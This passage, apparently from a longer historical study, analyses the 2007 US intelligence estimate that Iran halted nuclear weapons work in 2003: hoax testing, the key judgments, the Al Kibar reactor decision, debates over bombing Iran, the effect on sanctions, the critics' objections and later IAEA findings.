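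If the council had met Congress's deadline, it would presumably have told Congress again that Iran was determined to build weapons. By then the drafters had been following the new procedures for months without discovering the halt. They changed their minds because the agencies that collect intelligence obtained new information after years of trying.

### Testing for a hoax

The new material began to arrive in the first half of 2007, and Fingar stopped the process so that analysts could evaluate it. *US Finds That Iran Halted Nuclear Arms Bid in 2003* (Linzer and Warrick, 2007) reported that the material included intercepted calls between Iranian military commanders. In one, a senior officer complained that the nuclear programme had closed years earlier. When intelligence officials began to brief the president's senior advisers in July, several advisers suggested that Iran had staged the conversations.

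Iran had an obvious motive to fake a halt, since appearing to have stopped could help it escape sanctions or an attack. Analysts therefore spent months looking for signs of deception. They rechecked the new and old information against each other, and "red teams" of officers tried to find holes in the evidence. The drafters also wrote an annex of alternative hypotheses about what the information might mean for Iran's intentions and capabilities.

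An invented example shows why the analysts needed to do more than listen to the intercepted calls. Imagine 1,000 situations like theirs. In 2005 they believed that Iran was probably still building a weapon, so suppose that the programme continues in 800 of these situations and has really stopped in 200. Suppose also that American eavesdroppers hear an officer complain about the halt in one in five of those 200 situations, or 40.

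If the programme continues, there is no halt to complain about, so assume any such call is a hoax. Suppose Iran would attempt this hoax in 5 per cent of the 800 situations, or 40, and the Americans would overhear it in 60 per cent of those, or 24, because Iran wants them to. The analysts would then hear a complaint in 64 situations, of which 40 involve a real halt and 24 a hoax. One call therefore raises the probability of a real halt from 20 per cent to 62.5 per cent.

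Writing *d* for the chance that Iran would attempt the hoax if its programme were continuing, the calculation is:

probability of a real halt = (0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 × *d*)

The answer changes greatly with *d*, and it also changes if the analysts can find further checks. Suppose a real halt would pass each check nine times in ten, and a hoax only three times in ten. The figures below are illustrative.

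| Assumed chance of a hoax (*d*) | Real halt, after the call alone | After passing one check | After passing two checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 96% | 99% |
| 5% | 63% | 83% | 94% |
| 20% | 29% | 56% | 79% |
| 50% | 14% | 33% | 60% |

Two analysts could hear the same call and reasonably disagree about whether the programme had halted, if one thought a hoax far more likely than the other did. With these numbers, an analyst who puts *d* above one third should treat the complaint as evidence that the programme is *continuing*. CIA analysts had dismissed Iraq's account of the aluminium tubes in much the same way.

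The checks bring the two analysts closer to agreement if the checks are independent of each other. Ten more calls between the same commanders would not count as ten checks, because a single hoax could produce them all. A report from a spy with no connection to the commanders would be stronger evidence than those ten calls.

The published evidence suggests the analysts had such checks but does not show how good those checks were. In *Fingar*, his interview with Bruno, the council's chairman denied that the material was "orchestrated disinformation" and said it covered a very wide spectrum. Goodman and Bowen (2008), in *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"*, inferred that the agencies must have had several new sources of different kinds, because they would not have risked such a reversal on one or two. Their inference is reasonable, but it assumes the agencies were careful, which is part of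 what an outsider would want to establish.

A hoax would also have contradicted Iran's constant denials, because an officer who complains that a weapons programme has closed is admitting that there was one. The new estimate expressed more confidence than earlier ones that Iran had run a secret programme and lied about it. Iran's leaders might have accepted that damage to avoid being bombed, but it is a reason to think a hoax less likely.

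In an article reposted by Pundita (2007), John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, noted that intelligence officials had called deception "possible" but not "likely", and objected that these were hardly scientific conclusions. He was right that the words are vague. "Not likely" could mean a chance of 2 per cent or 40 per cent, and someone deciding whether to bomb Iran might treat those very differently. But his objection does not show that Iran staged the halt, and a leader who attacked because deception was possible would need some idea of how probable it was.

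### Questioning the draft

The finished estimate was about 140 pages long and had 1,500 source notes. Agency representatives went through the draft line by line in several multi-day rounds of meetings, whereas the drafters of the Iraq estimate had held one long meeting. Before the agency heads saw the draft, Fingar's standards staff reviewed it independently, a step he had added to the process.

Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, later recalled keeping Fingar and Vann Van Diepen, the national intelligence officer for weapons of mass destruction, in his office for several whole afternoons, playing "stump the dummy" and telling them to prove their case. He thought they did. Hayden was not a neutral witness, because his own analysts had played a large part in the estimate he was defending. But his questioning gave Fingar and Van Diepen a chance to find weak points before the president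 read their conclusions.

Outsiders cannot repeat these checks. Fingar points out in a later essay, *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE*, that the government released only three pages of the estimate, and that most critics and defenders have had only those pages to work from. The public therefore knows that the drafters considered alternatives, but not what the alternatives were or how close any came to being accepted.

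The agency heads approved the estimate at a meeting on 27 November 2007. They had decided at the start of the meeting not to publish even the key judgments, but President Bush reversed that decision within days. The agency heads thought the halt so important that they put it in the first sentence. This was also consistent with the new Directive 203, which encouraged analysts to draw attention to a changed judgment.

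### The key judgments

The estimate begins with the agencies' judgment, held with high confidence, that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program". In the same sentence they judged, with moderate-to-high confidence, that Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons.

The agencies were most confident about the past. They had high confidence that Iranian military bodies had worked on nuclear weapons under government direction until the autumn of 2003, and that the halt had lasted at least several years. They had only moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted the programme by mid-2007, and they did not know whether it currently intended to develop nuclear weapons. They could say least about the future, which is what a government considering a preventive attack most needs to know about. They lacked the intelligence to judge confidently whether Iran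 would maintain the halt indefinitely or had already set conditions for ending it.

The Energy Department, which had been right about the aluminium tubes, and the National Intelligence Council had reservations about the halt itself. They accepted that the known activities had stopped, but because of gaps in the intelligence, they had only moderate confidence that Iran had halted its *entire* nuclear weapons programme. The other agencies were more confident that no separate effort had escaped their notice. A reader who stopped after the estimate's first sentence would have missed this disagreement, which appears a few lines later with a reason, as the new procedures required.

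The agencies also estimated when Iran could produce enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon. They judged with moderate confidence that late 2009 was the earliest possible date but very unlikely, and that Iran would probably be able to do it between 2010 and 2015. The State Department's intelligence bureau expected technical and management problems and thought Iran was unlikely to succeed before 2013. All the agencies recognized that Iran might not succeed until after 2015. They were highly confident that Iran could not produce and extract enough plutonium, the other material for a bomb, before about 2015.

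| Question | May 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Does Iran intend to build nuclear weapons? | It is determined to, but is not immovable (high confidence) | Current intention unknown; Iran is at least keeping the option open (moderate-to-high confidence) |
| Is it working on a weapon? | No separate judgment in the published comparison | Work stopped in autumn 2003 (high confidence) and had not restarted by mid-2007 (moderate confidence) |
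| When might it succeed? | A weapon is unlikely before the early to middle 2010s (moderate confidence) | Enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon probably between 2010 and 2015 (moderate confidence) |
| What is the earliest date? | Enough fissile material by the end of the decade, if progress speeds up | Enough highly enriched uranium in late 2009, but this is very unlikely (moderate confidence) |

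The estimated dates barely changed, although the later ones refer to material for a weapon and not to a finished weapon. Goodman and Bowen note that American agencies had been predicting since the mid-1990s that Iran would have a bomb within five to ten years. The judgment about Iran's intentions did change. The drafters had also changed their starting point, stating in the introduction that they did not assume Iran wanted nuclear weapons. Squassoni (2007), in *Understanding the NIE*, saw this as a reaction against the 2005 Iran judgment and the 2002 Iraq estimate, which had assumed Iraq's intentions and interpreted its capabilities to match. She still advised scepticism about any judgment of intentions, because very few people in a secretive state know its real plans.

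The agencies were highly confident that Iran had stopped mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure after the exposure of its secret nuclear work. From this they inferred that Iran's leaders weighed advantages and disadvantages and might be more open to influence than the agencies had thought. They suggested that some mix of threats and opportunities might persuade Iran to extend the halt, but they found it hard to specify the mix. They also warned that persuading Iran to give up nuclear weapons for good would be difficult, and that Iran could reverse any decision to do so.

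Goodman and Bowen complained that the published text did not explain what the pressure had been, and listed several possible sources. In 2003, inspectors were uncovering awkward evidence, including past experiments that could have contributed to a trigger for a bomb. European governments had made a trade agreement conditional on progress on the nuclear issue. The United States had just invaded Iraq, which removed one of Iran's enemies but brought another to its border. The explanation matters for policy. If Iran stopped because it feared invasion, it might start again once the threat receded. If it stopped because inspectors were getting close, an attack could remove that reason by leading Iran to expel them.

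### The footnote

A footnote to the first sentence defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design, weaponization, and covert work on uranium enrichment and on conversion, which prepares uranium for enrichment. The definition excluded the conversion and enrichment that Iran had declared to inspectors as civil. Iran could therefore install more enrichment centrifuges at Natanz every month, as it did throughout 2007, without contradicting the judgment that it had halted its nuclear weapons programme.

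Officials told Linzer and Warrick that the definition of a weapons programme excluded Iran's declared work because Iran was doing it openly and under international supervision. The agencies expected, with only moderate confidence, that Iran would use secret facilities if it decided to make material for a bomb. They also judged that Iran's secret enrichment work had probably stopped in 2003 and had probably not restarted by mid-2007.

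But enrichment is usually the hardest part of making a bomb. Squassoni reports that specialists generally assume a country can turn fissile material into a weapon within six months of obtaining it. If so, a country that stops designing warheads while learning to enrich uranium may delay its first bomb by only a few months. The halt was therefore much better evidence of what Iran's leaders wanted than of how soon they could have a bomb if they changed their minds. Goodman and Bowen thought the division between civil and military programmes obscured this problem, since Iran was perfecting a process it could use for either. They would have preferred "suspension" to "halt".

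The other key judgments did mention that enrichment was continuing and estimated when it might yield enough material for a bomb. Treverton criticises them for never stating plainly that the supply of fissile material, not weapon design, would determine how fast Iran could get one. The agency heads were writing for senior officials who already knew this. Treverton thinks the text should at least have opened with a prominent warning that it was not about the civil programme, the main target of American policy and UN sanctions.

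Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, later suggested a different remedy. He proposed a pie chart of everything the government would like to know about a problem like this, with each slice sized by its importance and marked to show how much the agencies knew. Whether Iran was enriching uranium would have had a larger slice than whether it was designing a weapon. An agency can be highly confident about something that matters less to the decision than what it leaves out, and the chart would have shown this in a way that statements of confidence cannot. In 2007 the most obvious target for American bombers was the enrichment plant at Natanz, and the footnote had excluded the plant's work from the halt.

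## Two decisions about bombing in 2007 and 2008

In 2007 American leaders thought about bombing a nuclear site in Syria as well as Natanz in Iran. In April Meir Dagan, the head of the Israeli intelligence service Mossad, brought pictures to Stephen Hadley's office in the White House of a reactor that Syria was secretly building in its eastern desert, near Al Kibar. President Bush declined to bomb the reactor, and he left office in January 2009 without attacking Iran. In his memoir, *Decision Points*, he attributed both outcomes partly to what his intelligence agencies had told him about weapons programmes.

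### The evidence on Al Kibar

The US government said nothing in public about the reactor until 24 April 2008, more than seven months after Israel destroyed it. Senior officials then briefed reporters on the evidence (transcript in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*, 2008). American analysts had learned in 2001 that North Korean nuclear specialists were working with high-level Syrians. By 2003 they judged that the contacts were probably nuclear, but they did not know where the work was taking place. Reports in 2005 pointed to one region of eastern Syria, and a search of satellite pictures found a large unidentified building near the Euphrates. It had no visible power supply, ventilation or cooling system of the kind a reactor needs. Syria had also added thin outer walls and a false roof, which hid an outline like that of North Korea's plutonium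 reactor at Yongbyon.

In the spring of 2007 the agencies obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some inside the building during construction. According to Israeli and German press reports relayed by Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer, in The National Interest's *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor*, Mossad got them from a Syrian official's laptop in London. Analysts compared the windows, doors and holes in the walls with those in satellite pictures. In one set they could trace a ventilation duct from the reactor hall to a window, then find the same duct and window from above. The agencies could therefore check a foreign partner's material against their own satellite pictures, whereas they had relied on Curveball without being able to question him.

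They also considered innocent explanations. The building had no power lines, so it was not there to generate electricity. It lacked the turbines and fuel storage of an oil-fired power station, and no pipes led from it for irrigation or water treatment. The case against a research reactor was weaker. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*, officials said only that Syria already had facilities better suited to research.

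Michael Hayden, the CIA director, recalled in the Miller Center's *Interview with Michael V. Hayden* (2019) that he had also shown the evidence to government laboratories and a few trusted outsiders. More reviewers would have given him more confidence, but he could not consult widely because word might have leaked. He joked that Syria would then have put a nursery school next to the reactor within fifteen minutes.

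In the summer of 2007 Hayden gave the president four judgments, each with its own level of confidence.

| Judgment | Confidence before the strike | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | Interior photographs that matched satellite pictures |
| Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for about ten years | High | A decade of reports on visits and contacts |
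| North Korea had helped to build this reactor | Medium | A design very like Yongbyon's, but no sighting of North Koreans at the site |
| The reactor was part of a Syrian weapons programme | Low | No other sensible use for it, but no sign of the other facilities a bomb requires |

The last rating confused reporters in 2008. A reactor makes plutonium inside its fuel, and a country that wants a bomb must then extract the plutonium in a reprocessing plant. Analysts had found no such plant in the region and no work on a warhead. They still believed that the reactor was for weapons, because they could think of no other reason for Syria to accept the expense and political risk. An intelligence official told reporters that "low confidence" meant that the agencies had less evidence and were relying more on inference, not that they were less sure.

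That use of the word was narrower than the National Intelligence Council's. Under the council's definitions, analysts can have high confidence in a judgment without abundant information if the question allows a solid answer. An analyst who had ruled out every peaceful use might reasonably have said "moderate". The label mattered because Bush gave it as a reason for not attacking.

### Bush's refusal and Israel's attack

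Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert called Bush and asked him to bomb the Syrian reactor. Bush's advisers discussed an air strike, and Ynet's *Bush admits considered attack on Iran* reports that Bush also considered a covert attack. The diplomatic alternative was to show the evidence to allies, then go with them to the IAEA to demand that Syria dismantle the reactor under inspection. If Syria refused, the United States would have a public justification for using force.

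In June, the advisers met in the White House residence so that the meeting would not appear on the president's calendar. Hayden remembers that Bush responded to Hayden's four judgments within two or three minutes. Bush said that his doctrine of preemption concerned imminent threats and did not apply when the CIA had low confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons programme. The invasion of Iraq would have been hard to justify by the same test, since American leaders feared a distant danger there rather than an imminent one.

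Dick Cheney, the vice president, argued for an American strike. In his memoir, quoted by Dawn, he recalls that Bush asked whether anyone agreed with him and "not a single hand went up". Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, and Robert Gates, the secretary of defence, preferred diplomacy. Rice later wrote that bombing on such uncertain intelligence would have been "reckless". Bush told Olmert he could not justify attacking a sovereign country "unless my intelligence agencies stand up and say it's a weapons program". According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Waterboarding and other 'Decision Points' in Bush's war on terror*, Bush also feared "severe blowback" from an attack without warning or public justification. Olmert called the reactor an existential matter for Israel and the American strategy "very disturbing".

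The agencies had in fact told Bush that it was a weapons programme, but he wanted them to say so with more confidence. This is the clearest case in the record of a confidence rating helping to restrain a president, though other factors also mattered a good deal. Nearly all his advisers opposed a strike, diplomacy had not yet been tried, and the Iraq error weighed on everyone involved. Cheney complained that the error had made key policymakers "very reluctant to consider robust options". Riedel agrees that it constrained Bush, but he blames the administration for exaggerating the Iraq intelligence and losing the trust it later needed.

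Hayden may also have tried to sway the decision. In Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011), the nuclear analyst Jeffrey Lewis quotes a report by the journalist Bob Woodward that Hayden deliberately shaped his briefing to discourage a strike because he thought the intelligence was weak. Directive 203, which McConnell issued that June, told analysts and managers not to distort assessments to support a policy. Nothing suggests that Hayden distorted this one, and officials gave reporters the same four ratings in 2008. But an official can influence a decision by choosing which true statement to stress, and no rule about confidence levels would reveal this.

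Lewis found the decision baffling because he could not see why anyone should take comfort from the agencies' failure to find a reprocessing plant. Syria might have hidden one or built one later. He also thought that any strike on the reactor should come before it started up. Bombing a running reactor can scatter radioactive material, and by early August 2007 the agencies thought that Syria could start this one at any time, though it probably needed weeks or months of testing. So Bush's plan to try diplomacy first and keep force in reserve might have left him with a much worse military option. Waiting for better evidence does little harm when a threat is years away, but at Al Kibar the United States could have lost its best chance to act by waiting.

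There was also some doubt about whose weapons the plutonium was for. Riedel suggests the missing reprocessing plant may mean Syria was producing plutonium for North Korea, at least at first. The officials at the 2008 briefing said they had examined this idea and rejected it. They thought North Korea was involved for the money.

Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor early on 6 September, without waiting for the diplomacy and before Syria had loaded any fuel. Israeli commandos had collected soil and plant samples near the site in August, according to Riedel. Syria denied that it had been a nuclear facility. On 10 October it blew up the remains, briefly exposing reinforced concrete structures where the CIA's computer model had placed them, and then buried the site. The White House (2008) said that this cover-up strengthened its belief that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. The agencies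 became more confident of North Korea's role, but seven months after the attack they still had only low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme.

American caution therefore meant that Israel, rather than the United States, bombed the reactor. The administration official at the 2008 briefing said that Israel had neither asked for a "green light" nor received one. But Lobe's *Gates on the Israeli Tail's Attempt to Wag the Dog in 2007* reproduces a passage from Gates's memoir in which he refers to Bush's "green light to Olmert on the Syrian reactor". A few lines later, Gates complains that Israel attacked Syria after the Americans had asked it not to. Perhaps Bush refused to attack, did little to stop Olmert and was pleased with the result. According to JTA, Bush later wrote that the strike restored the confidence in Israel that he had lost during its 2006 war in Lebanon.

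### Publishing the Iran judgments

The Syrian affair was still secret when the agencies finished their estimate on Iran, and they planned to keep the estimate secret too. On 24 October 2007 McConnell had set a policy that key judgments should stay classified, and he repeated this to journalists in mid-November. The agency heads approved the text on 27 November, and Bush received his briefing the next day. Over the weekend he decided to release the key judgments, and they came out on Monday 3 December.

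Treverton reports several motives for publication. Fingar thought it was partly a matter of honesty, because the United States had used its intelligence for years to persuade other governments that Iran was seeking a bomb, and so owed it to them to say that its assessment of part of the programme had changed. Bush wrote that he disliked the idea but wanted to "shape the news stories with the facts". Cheney said that everything leaks. Hadley worried that members of Congress would compare the new estimate with the published judgment from 2005 and accuse the White House of hiding the difference.

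The same worry prevented officials from rewriting the text for the public. McConnell came back with only trivial changes, which Hadley compared to replacing "happy" with "glad". Larger changes would have invited comparison with the 2002 white paper on Iraq, from which officials had dropped the agencies' doubts. Hadley called the result "a Greek tragedy", because the effort to avoid repeating the 2002 error kept officials from adding explanations that might have stopped the public from being misled in the opposite direction.

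In the White House's *Press Briefing by National Security Advisor Stephen Hadley* (2007), Hadley called the estimate "good news" on balance. He said it confirmed that Iran had run a secret weapons programme and suggested that pressure had worked. He stressed that Iran was still learning to make weapons-grade material, read out the footnote, and said American policy would not change.

Reporters asked why the government had been wrong for two years. In October Bush had told them that anyone interested in avoiding "World War III" should want to keep Iran from the knowledge needed to make a nuclear weapon, and they asked whether he had been exaggerating the threat. Hadley answered that Bush had been repeating what the agencies then believed. The agencies had told the president that they had new information but had asked for time to work out what it meant. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad,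 called the estimate a "great victory".

The intelligence officials soon regretted the wording. At the Syria briefing in April 2008, one of them volunteered that an "unfortunate choice of words" had misled the press. He said Iran had stopped only "one narrow piece" of its effort, the design of a warhead, and was still pursuing missiles and fissile material. His correction understated the halt described in the estimate. The estimate's definition of a weapons programme also covered secret enrichment, and the agencies had judged that Iran had probably stopped that too.

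### Whether the estimate stopped an American strike

The most important evidence that the estimate restrained Bush is his own account. He wrote that it "tied my hands on the military side", in a passage quoted by Common Dreams' *Warmonger*. He asked how he could explain bombing the nuclear facilities of a country that his own agencies said had "no active nuclear weapons program". He had taken the military option seriously enough to have the Pentagon study what a strike would require. When the key judgments came out, Mother Jones' *Iran Hawks Down?* called them devastating for the case for military action in the near future.

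The Syrian decision supports him in one respect. In the summer of 2007 Bush told Olmert that he needed his agencies to say that Syria had a weapons programme. Until that November, the agencies were saying something close to this about Iran, which they judged with high confidence to be determined to build nuclear weapons. The new estimate removed this justification.

But Bush did not use that justification in the two and a half years he had it. The agencies had made the stronger judgment in May 2005, and Iran had resumed enrichment in January 2006. In the same memoir, Bush called military action "my last resort". No participant's account describes a strike that he had ordered, scheduled or even provisionally approved before he read the estimate.

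Bush's military and civilian advisers gave him other reasons to hold back. The United States was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Gates was determined to avoid a third war while those two lasted. Iran Times (2014), summarizing his memoir, reports that he thought the troops were overstretched and the public was tired of war. When King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia asked him in July 2007 for a full-scale attack on Iran's military, Gates was furious at what he took to be a request to use Americans as mercenaries. Admiral William Fallon, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, had let it be known that there would be no war with Iran while he was in command. *Warmonger*, a fiercely anti-Bush article, credits the estimate with halting the push for war but concedes that the generals and admirals might have been needed to keep it from resuming. Cheney said in 2009 that he had probably been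 a bigger advocate of military action than any of his colleagues.

The debate of May 2008 is the best evidence of how the estimate worked in practice, because it took place five months after publication. (Lobe dates the debate to 2007, but Gates places the argument over the Syrian reactor "the year before", which puts the debate in 2008.) On 10 May, during a discussion of Afghanistan with the military chiefs, Bush suddenly asked whether anyone was thinking about military action against Iran, adding that this was "not a call to arms". Evidently he still had the idea in mind despite the estimate, but was not about to act on it.

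Two days later his advisers met to consider Israel's requests for military help that would have greatly improved its ability to strike Iran's nuclear sites. Just Security's *A Guide to Revelations in Robert Gates' Book (Duty)* cites a report by David Sanger of the New York Times that Israel had asked for bunker-busting bombs and permission to fly over Iraq. Gates spoke first and recommended refusing every request. He argued that granting any of them would signal support for an Israeli attack and hand decisions about vital American interests to a government that had just ignored American wishes over Syria.

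He expected an attack to delay Iran's nuclear program by only one to three years. He thought it would also unite Iranians behind their most radical leaders and convince them that they needed a bomb. Unlike Syria, Iran could retaliate by attacking Americans in Iraq, acting through Lebanon and disrupting oil supplies from the Gulf. He added that the president's own conditions for preemptive war had not been met and that "our own intelligence estimate would be used against us".

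Cheney disagreed with all of it. He said that if the United States would not act, it should give Israel whatever Israel needed. Otherwise, people would say in twenty years that the Bush administration could have stopped a nuclear Iran. Gates retorted that people might instead say the administration had made a nuclear Iran inevitable. Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described how hard a successful attack would be. Hadley said nothing, and Bush did not commit himself.

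Gates left the meeting worried and sent Bush a further private appeal, arguing that there was still time and that the military option would probably remain available for several years. Bush eventually turned the Israelis down. Gates had also argued that because the US Air Force controlled Iraqi airspace, an Israeli raid across it would look like an American one, and the Iraqi government might respond by ordering American troops out. He thought this was his most effective military point, and even Cheney grudgingly came to accept it.

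Gates did use the estimate to argue against a strike, but it was one of many arguments and he did not consider it his strongest. It made a strike harder to defend in public, to allies and to Congress, but it probably did not prevent one. Memoirs cannot settle the matter, because they were written after the event by people with reputations to protect. A president criticised for leaving Iran's nuclear programme standing has an obvious reason to say that the intelligence agencies made it impossible for him to attack. Gates had opposed attacking Iran all along, and he may have made his colleagues sound more eager for war, or his own arguments more decisive, than they were. According to Iran Times, he wrote that Bush never gave a thought to attacking Iran, which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon study and the president's question on 10 May.

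The missing evidence is mostly about timing. The estimate would look decisive if records showed that the Pentagon's planning sped up through the autumn of 2007 and stopped in December. If planning never went beyond a study, or continued unchanged into 2008, the estimate would look like one more objection to an attack that Bush did not much want. The published accounts fit this second possibility better, but they do not rule out that he would have become more willing to attack in his last year if the agencies had repeated their 2005 judgment.

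### The effect on sanctions

Gates opposed bombing Iran, yet he hated the estimate. According to a CIA-published review of his memoir, he called it a "self-inflicted, grievous blow" and wrote that no single estimate in his career had done more harm to American security and diplomacy. In an early 2008 interview quoted by Common Dreams (2010), he complained to Sanger that it had "made our effort to strengthen sanctions more difficult". Hadley had anticipated this at his December briefing, when he predicted that many people would decide the problem was less serious than they had thought and relax.

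Bush wrote that momentum for new sanctions faded among the Europeans, Russians and Chinese. He quoted Sanger on the paradox that the estimate had relieved the pressure that, according to the agencies, had made Iran stop. If pressure had brought about the halt, governments had reason to keep it up. But they had joined in largely because they feared an Iranian bomb, and they had just learned that Iran was not designing one.

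The UN Security Council continued to impose sanctions on Iran after the estimate's release. On 3 March 2008, three months later, it passed Resolution 1803, its third round. The resolution extended the earlier asset freezes to more people and companies and imposed the first mandatory travel ban, on a short list of Iranians. It also called on states to be wary of dealing with Iranian banks, naming two, and to inspect certain Iranian cargoes. Fourteen members voted for it and Indonesia abstained. The votes on the two earlier rounds, in December 2006 and March 2007, had been unanimous. The Council did not impose another round until 2010.

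It is hard to say how much of this the estimate caused. Without it, the resolution might have been tougher or come sooner. But Russia had been unconvinced from the start. In October 2007, two months before the estimate's release, President Putin said he had no information that Iran was trying to produce nuclear weapons. The estimate gave Russian and Chinese diplomats a better argument for a position they already held. The estimate may have mattered more to governments that had trusted the American judgment of 2005, but Britain and France, the most important of these, kept pressing for sanctions.

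### The critics and the replies

James Phillips of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, compiled the fullest list of objections at the time. *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* (Phillips 2008) included complaints from former officials, Israeli analysts and others. The complaints about presentation have held up better than the accusations about motive.

John Bolton asked whether McConnell really believed that the estimate's first sentence was its most important point and, if not, why it came first. Bolton argued that the agencies had either meant to undermine the president's policy, a "sin of commission", or failed to notice how explosive the sentence was, a sin of omission. Treverton calls this critique "overheated but not wrong". The sentence came first because the council's new rules encouraged analysts to draw attention to a changed judgment,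 so its placement did not require a political motive. But Treverton finds it hard to believe that the drafters did not foresee its effect, at least on Congress. Fingar had worried before the release that the judgment might leak and that people would distort it if they read it without the others. He complained that "spin and fantasy" replaced serious discussion for months afterward.

Phillips also accused the agencies of using a definition that left out the danger. Iran had about 3,000 centrifuges running at Natanz and planned to install 54,000, though its only power reactor under construction was to run on Russian fuel. James Schlesinger, a former director of the CIA, objected that the footnote left out the hardest part of getting a bomb. Fingar replied that the agencies had not changed their estimate of when Iran could have enough highly enriched uranium, which set the pace of the whole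 programme. He had expected officials to stress this at the December briefings. Fingar is right about the contents of the estimate, and Phillips goes too far when he claims that the agencies accepted Iran's enrichment as purely civilian. They classed it as "declared civil work" but still warned that Iran could use it for a bomb. However, the key judgments were inadequate if Fingar had to rely on a briefing to convey the most important fact about the programme.

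The critics also complained that the published judgments did not mention missiles. Phillips thought it made little sense for Iran to build such inaccurate long-range missiles unless it meant to arm them with nuclear warheads. The intelligence official at the Syria briefing replied, in effect, that the intended readers already knew that a nuclear force needs fissile material, a warhead and something to carry it. That is a fair defence of a secret document, but people who read the public version may not have known this.

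Critics asked how soon the agencies would notice if Iran restarted its weapons program, since they had taken about four years to notice that it had stopped. An Israeli analyst quoted by Phillips asked how the Americans could be so sure about Iran when they had not known at all about Al Kibar, a reactor that Syria had worked on for seven years and Israel had discovered only recently. It was a little unfair to say that the Americans had not known, since their analysts had spotted the building and suspected nuclear cooperation, but they did not recognize it as a reactor until a foreign partner helped them. Treverton concedes the main point and says that the council itself doubted it would quickly detect a restart. This difficulty is a reason to watch Iran closely and to distrust any assurance that the halt will last. It is a weaker objection to the judgment that the halt had happened, because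 the agencies had fresh evidence for that judgment.

Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, thought that the agencies had misread Iran's motives. American troops were in Afghanistan and about to invade Iraq, he wrote, so Iran's leaders might well have decided that they had to show restraint. He dated the halt to February 2003, several months earlier than the agencies did, but his argument applies at least as well to the autumn, after Saddam had fallen. Phillips added that there was little other serious pressure on Iran that year. If Kissinger was right, an estimate that made an attack look unlikely might have weakened Iran's reason to keep the program halted, though Treverton treats the dispute as minor.

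The most serious charge was that the analysts had tried to make policy. Bolton claimed that several of them were former State Department officials who had long held benign views of Iran and were now "recycling" them as intelligence. Phillips objected to the suggestion that a mix of threats and opportunities might persuade Iran to extend the halt, because he considered it advice rather than analysis. Bush also wrote that he hoped the analysts had not been trying to influence policy, and wondered whether they had underestimated Iran for fear of repeating the Iraq mistake.

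Douglas Feith, a former under secretary of defence, and several others made a version of this accusation to Hayden in person, blaming Fingar and Van Diepen. Hayden answered that the two men had proved their case to him. He did not address their motives, but those matter less if the evidence was good. The history of the draft also counts against Bolton. In June 2007 the same officials were ready to approve an estimate that repeated the judgment of 2005, which they would hardly have done if they had wanted to restrain the president.

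The passage on threats and opportunities comes closer to policy advice. A leader choosing between bombing and diplomacy needs to know what might change Iran's behaviour, and analysts can properly try to answer that question. They did not say that the president should prefer diplomacy, but a judgment of that kind favours one policy over another, whatever they intend. Kissinger called the result an "extraordinary spectacle", in which the president's national security adviser had to defend the president's policy against his own government's intelligence estimate. Treverton agrees with him on this. He recommends that intelligence chiefs warn an administration early about which judgments are changing, without letting it dictate them, and write every set of key judgments on the assumption that the public will read it.

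## Later evidence on the estimate, and the turn to covert sabotage

Between 2008 and 2024, much more evidence emerged about whether Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003. The IAEA published two investigations, and Israel stole part of Iran's nuclear files from a warehouse in Tehran. Nearly all of this evidence indicates that Iran closed a large, organized weapons programme late in 2003. The remaining dispute is whether Iran then stopped the work or continued it in a smaller, better hidden programme. Meanwhile, the United States and Israel were secretly sabotaging the enrichment plant at Natanz.

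### Reaffirmation and inspection

American intelligence chiefs stood by the estimate. In January 2010 General Ronald Burgess, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Voice of America that its "bottom line assessments" still held, but added that "we don't know what we don't know". James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress in 2011 and 2012 that Iran was keeping its options open and that the agencies did not know whether it would eventually decide to build a weapon. Treverton, who collected these statements, found that new information and fresh reviews of the old tended to confirm the 2007 judgment. Fingar wrote in *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE* that the agencies had re-examined the evidence several times in twelve years and upheld the findings each time. But Fingar had overseen the estimate, and the agencies were reviewing their own work, so these reviews are not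 independent confirmation that it was accurate.

In November 2011 the IAEA set out what it knew about Iran's weapons work. One member state had given it over a thousand pages of documents, which Iran called forgeries, and more than ten states had supplied other information. Its inspectors also had satellite pictures and interviews with people involved. The agency judged the material credible overall (IAEA, 2011). Its report described the AMAD Plan, a programme run by Mohsen Fakhrizadeh that included work on high explosives, a missile warhead and a secret source of uranium.

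According to the member states' information, senior Iranian officials issued a "halt order" in late 2003 and the work stopped "rather abruptly". Staff stayed on to record their results, and workplaces were then cleaned or cleared to leave little trace of the work. This closely matches the estimate. But the inspectors did not name the states, and if the United States was one of them, some of the agreement comes from counting the same evidence twice.

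The inspectors' information differed from the estimate on why Iran had halted its weapons work. The American agencies had stressed the scrutiny and pressure that followed the exposure of Iran's secret nuclear work. The inspectors heard that Iran's leaders had been worried about security in Iraq and neighbouring countries, which is closer to Kissinger's explanation that they feared the American army.

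They also had information that some of the work had resumed after 2003 under Fakhrizadeh, and they thought some might still be going on. They believed they understood Iran's activities up to the end of 2003 well, but its later activities less well. David Albright, a former inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, told the news agency IPS at the time that he was comforted by evidence that "pressure worked" and that Iran had stopped its structured programme. He later became one of the estimate's most persistent critics.

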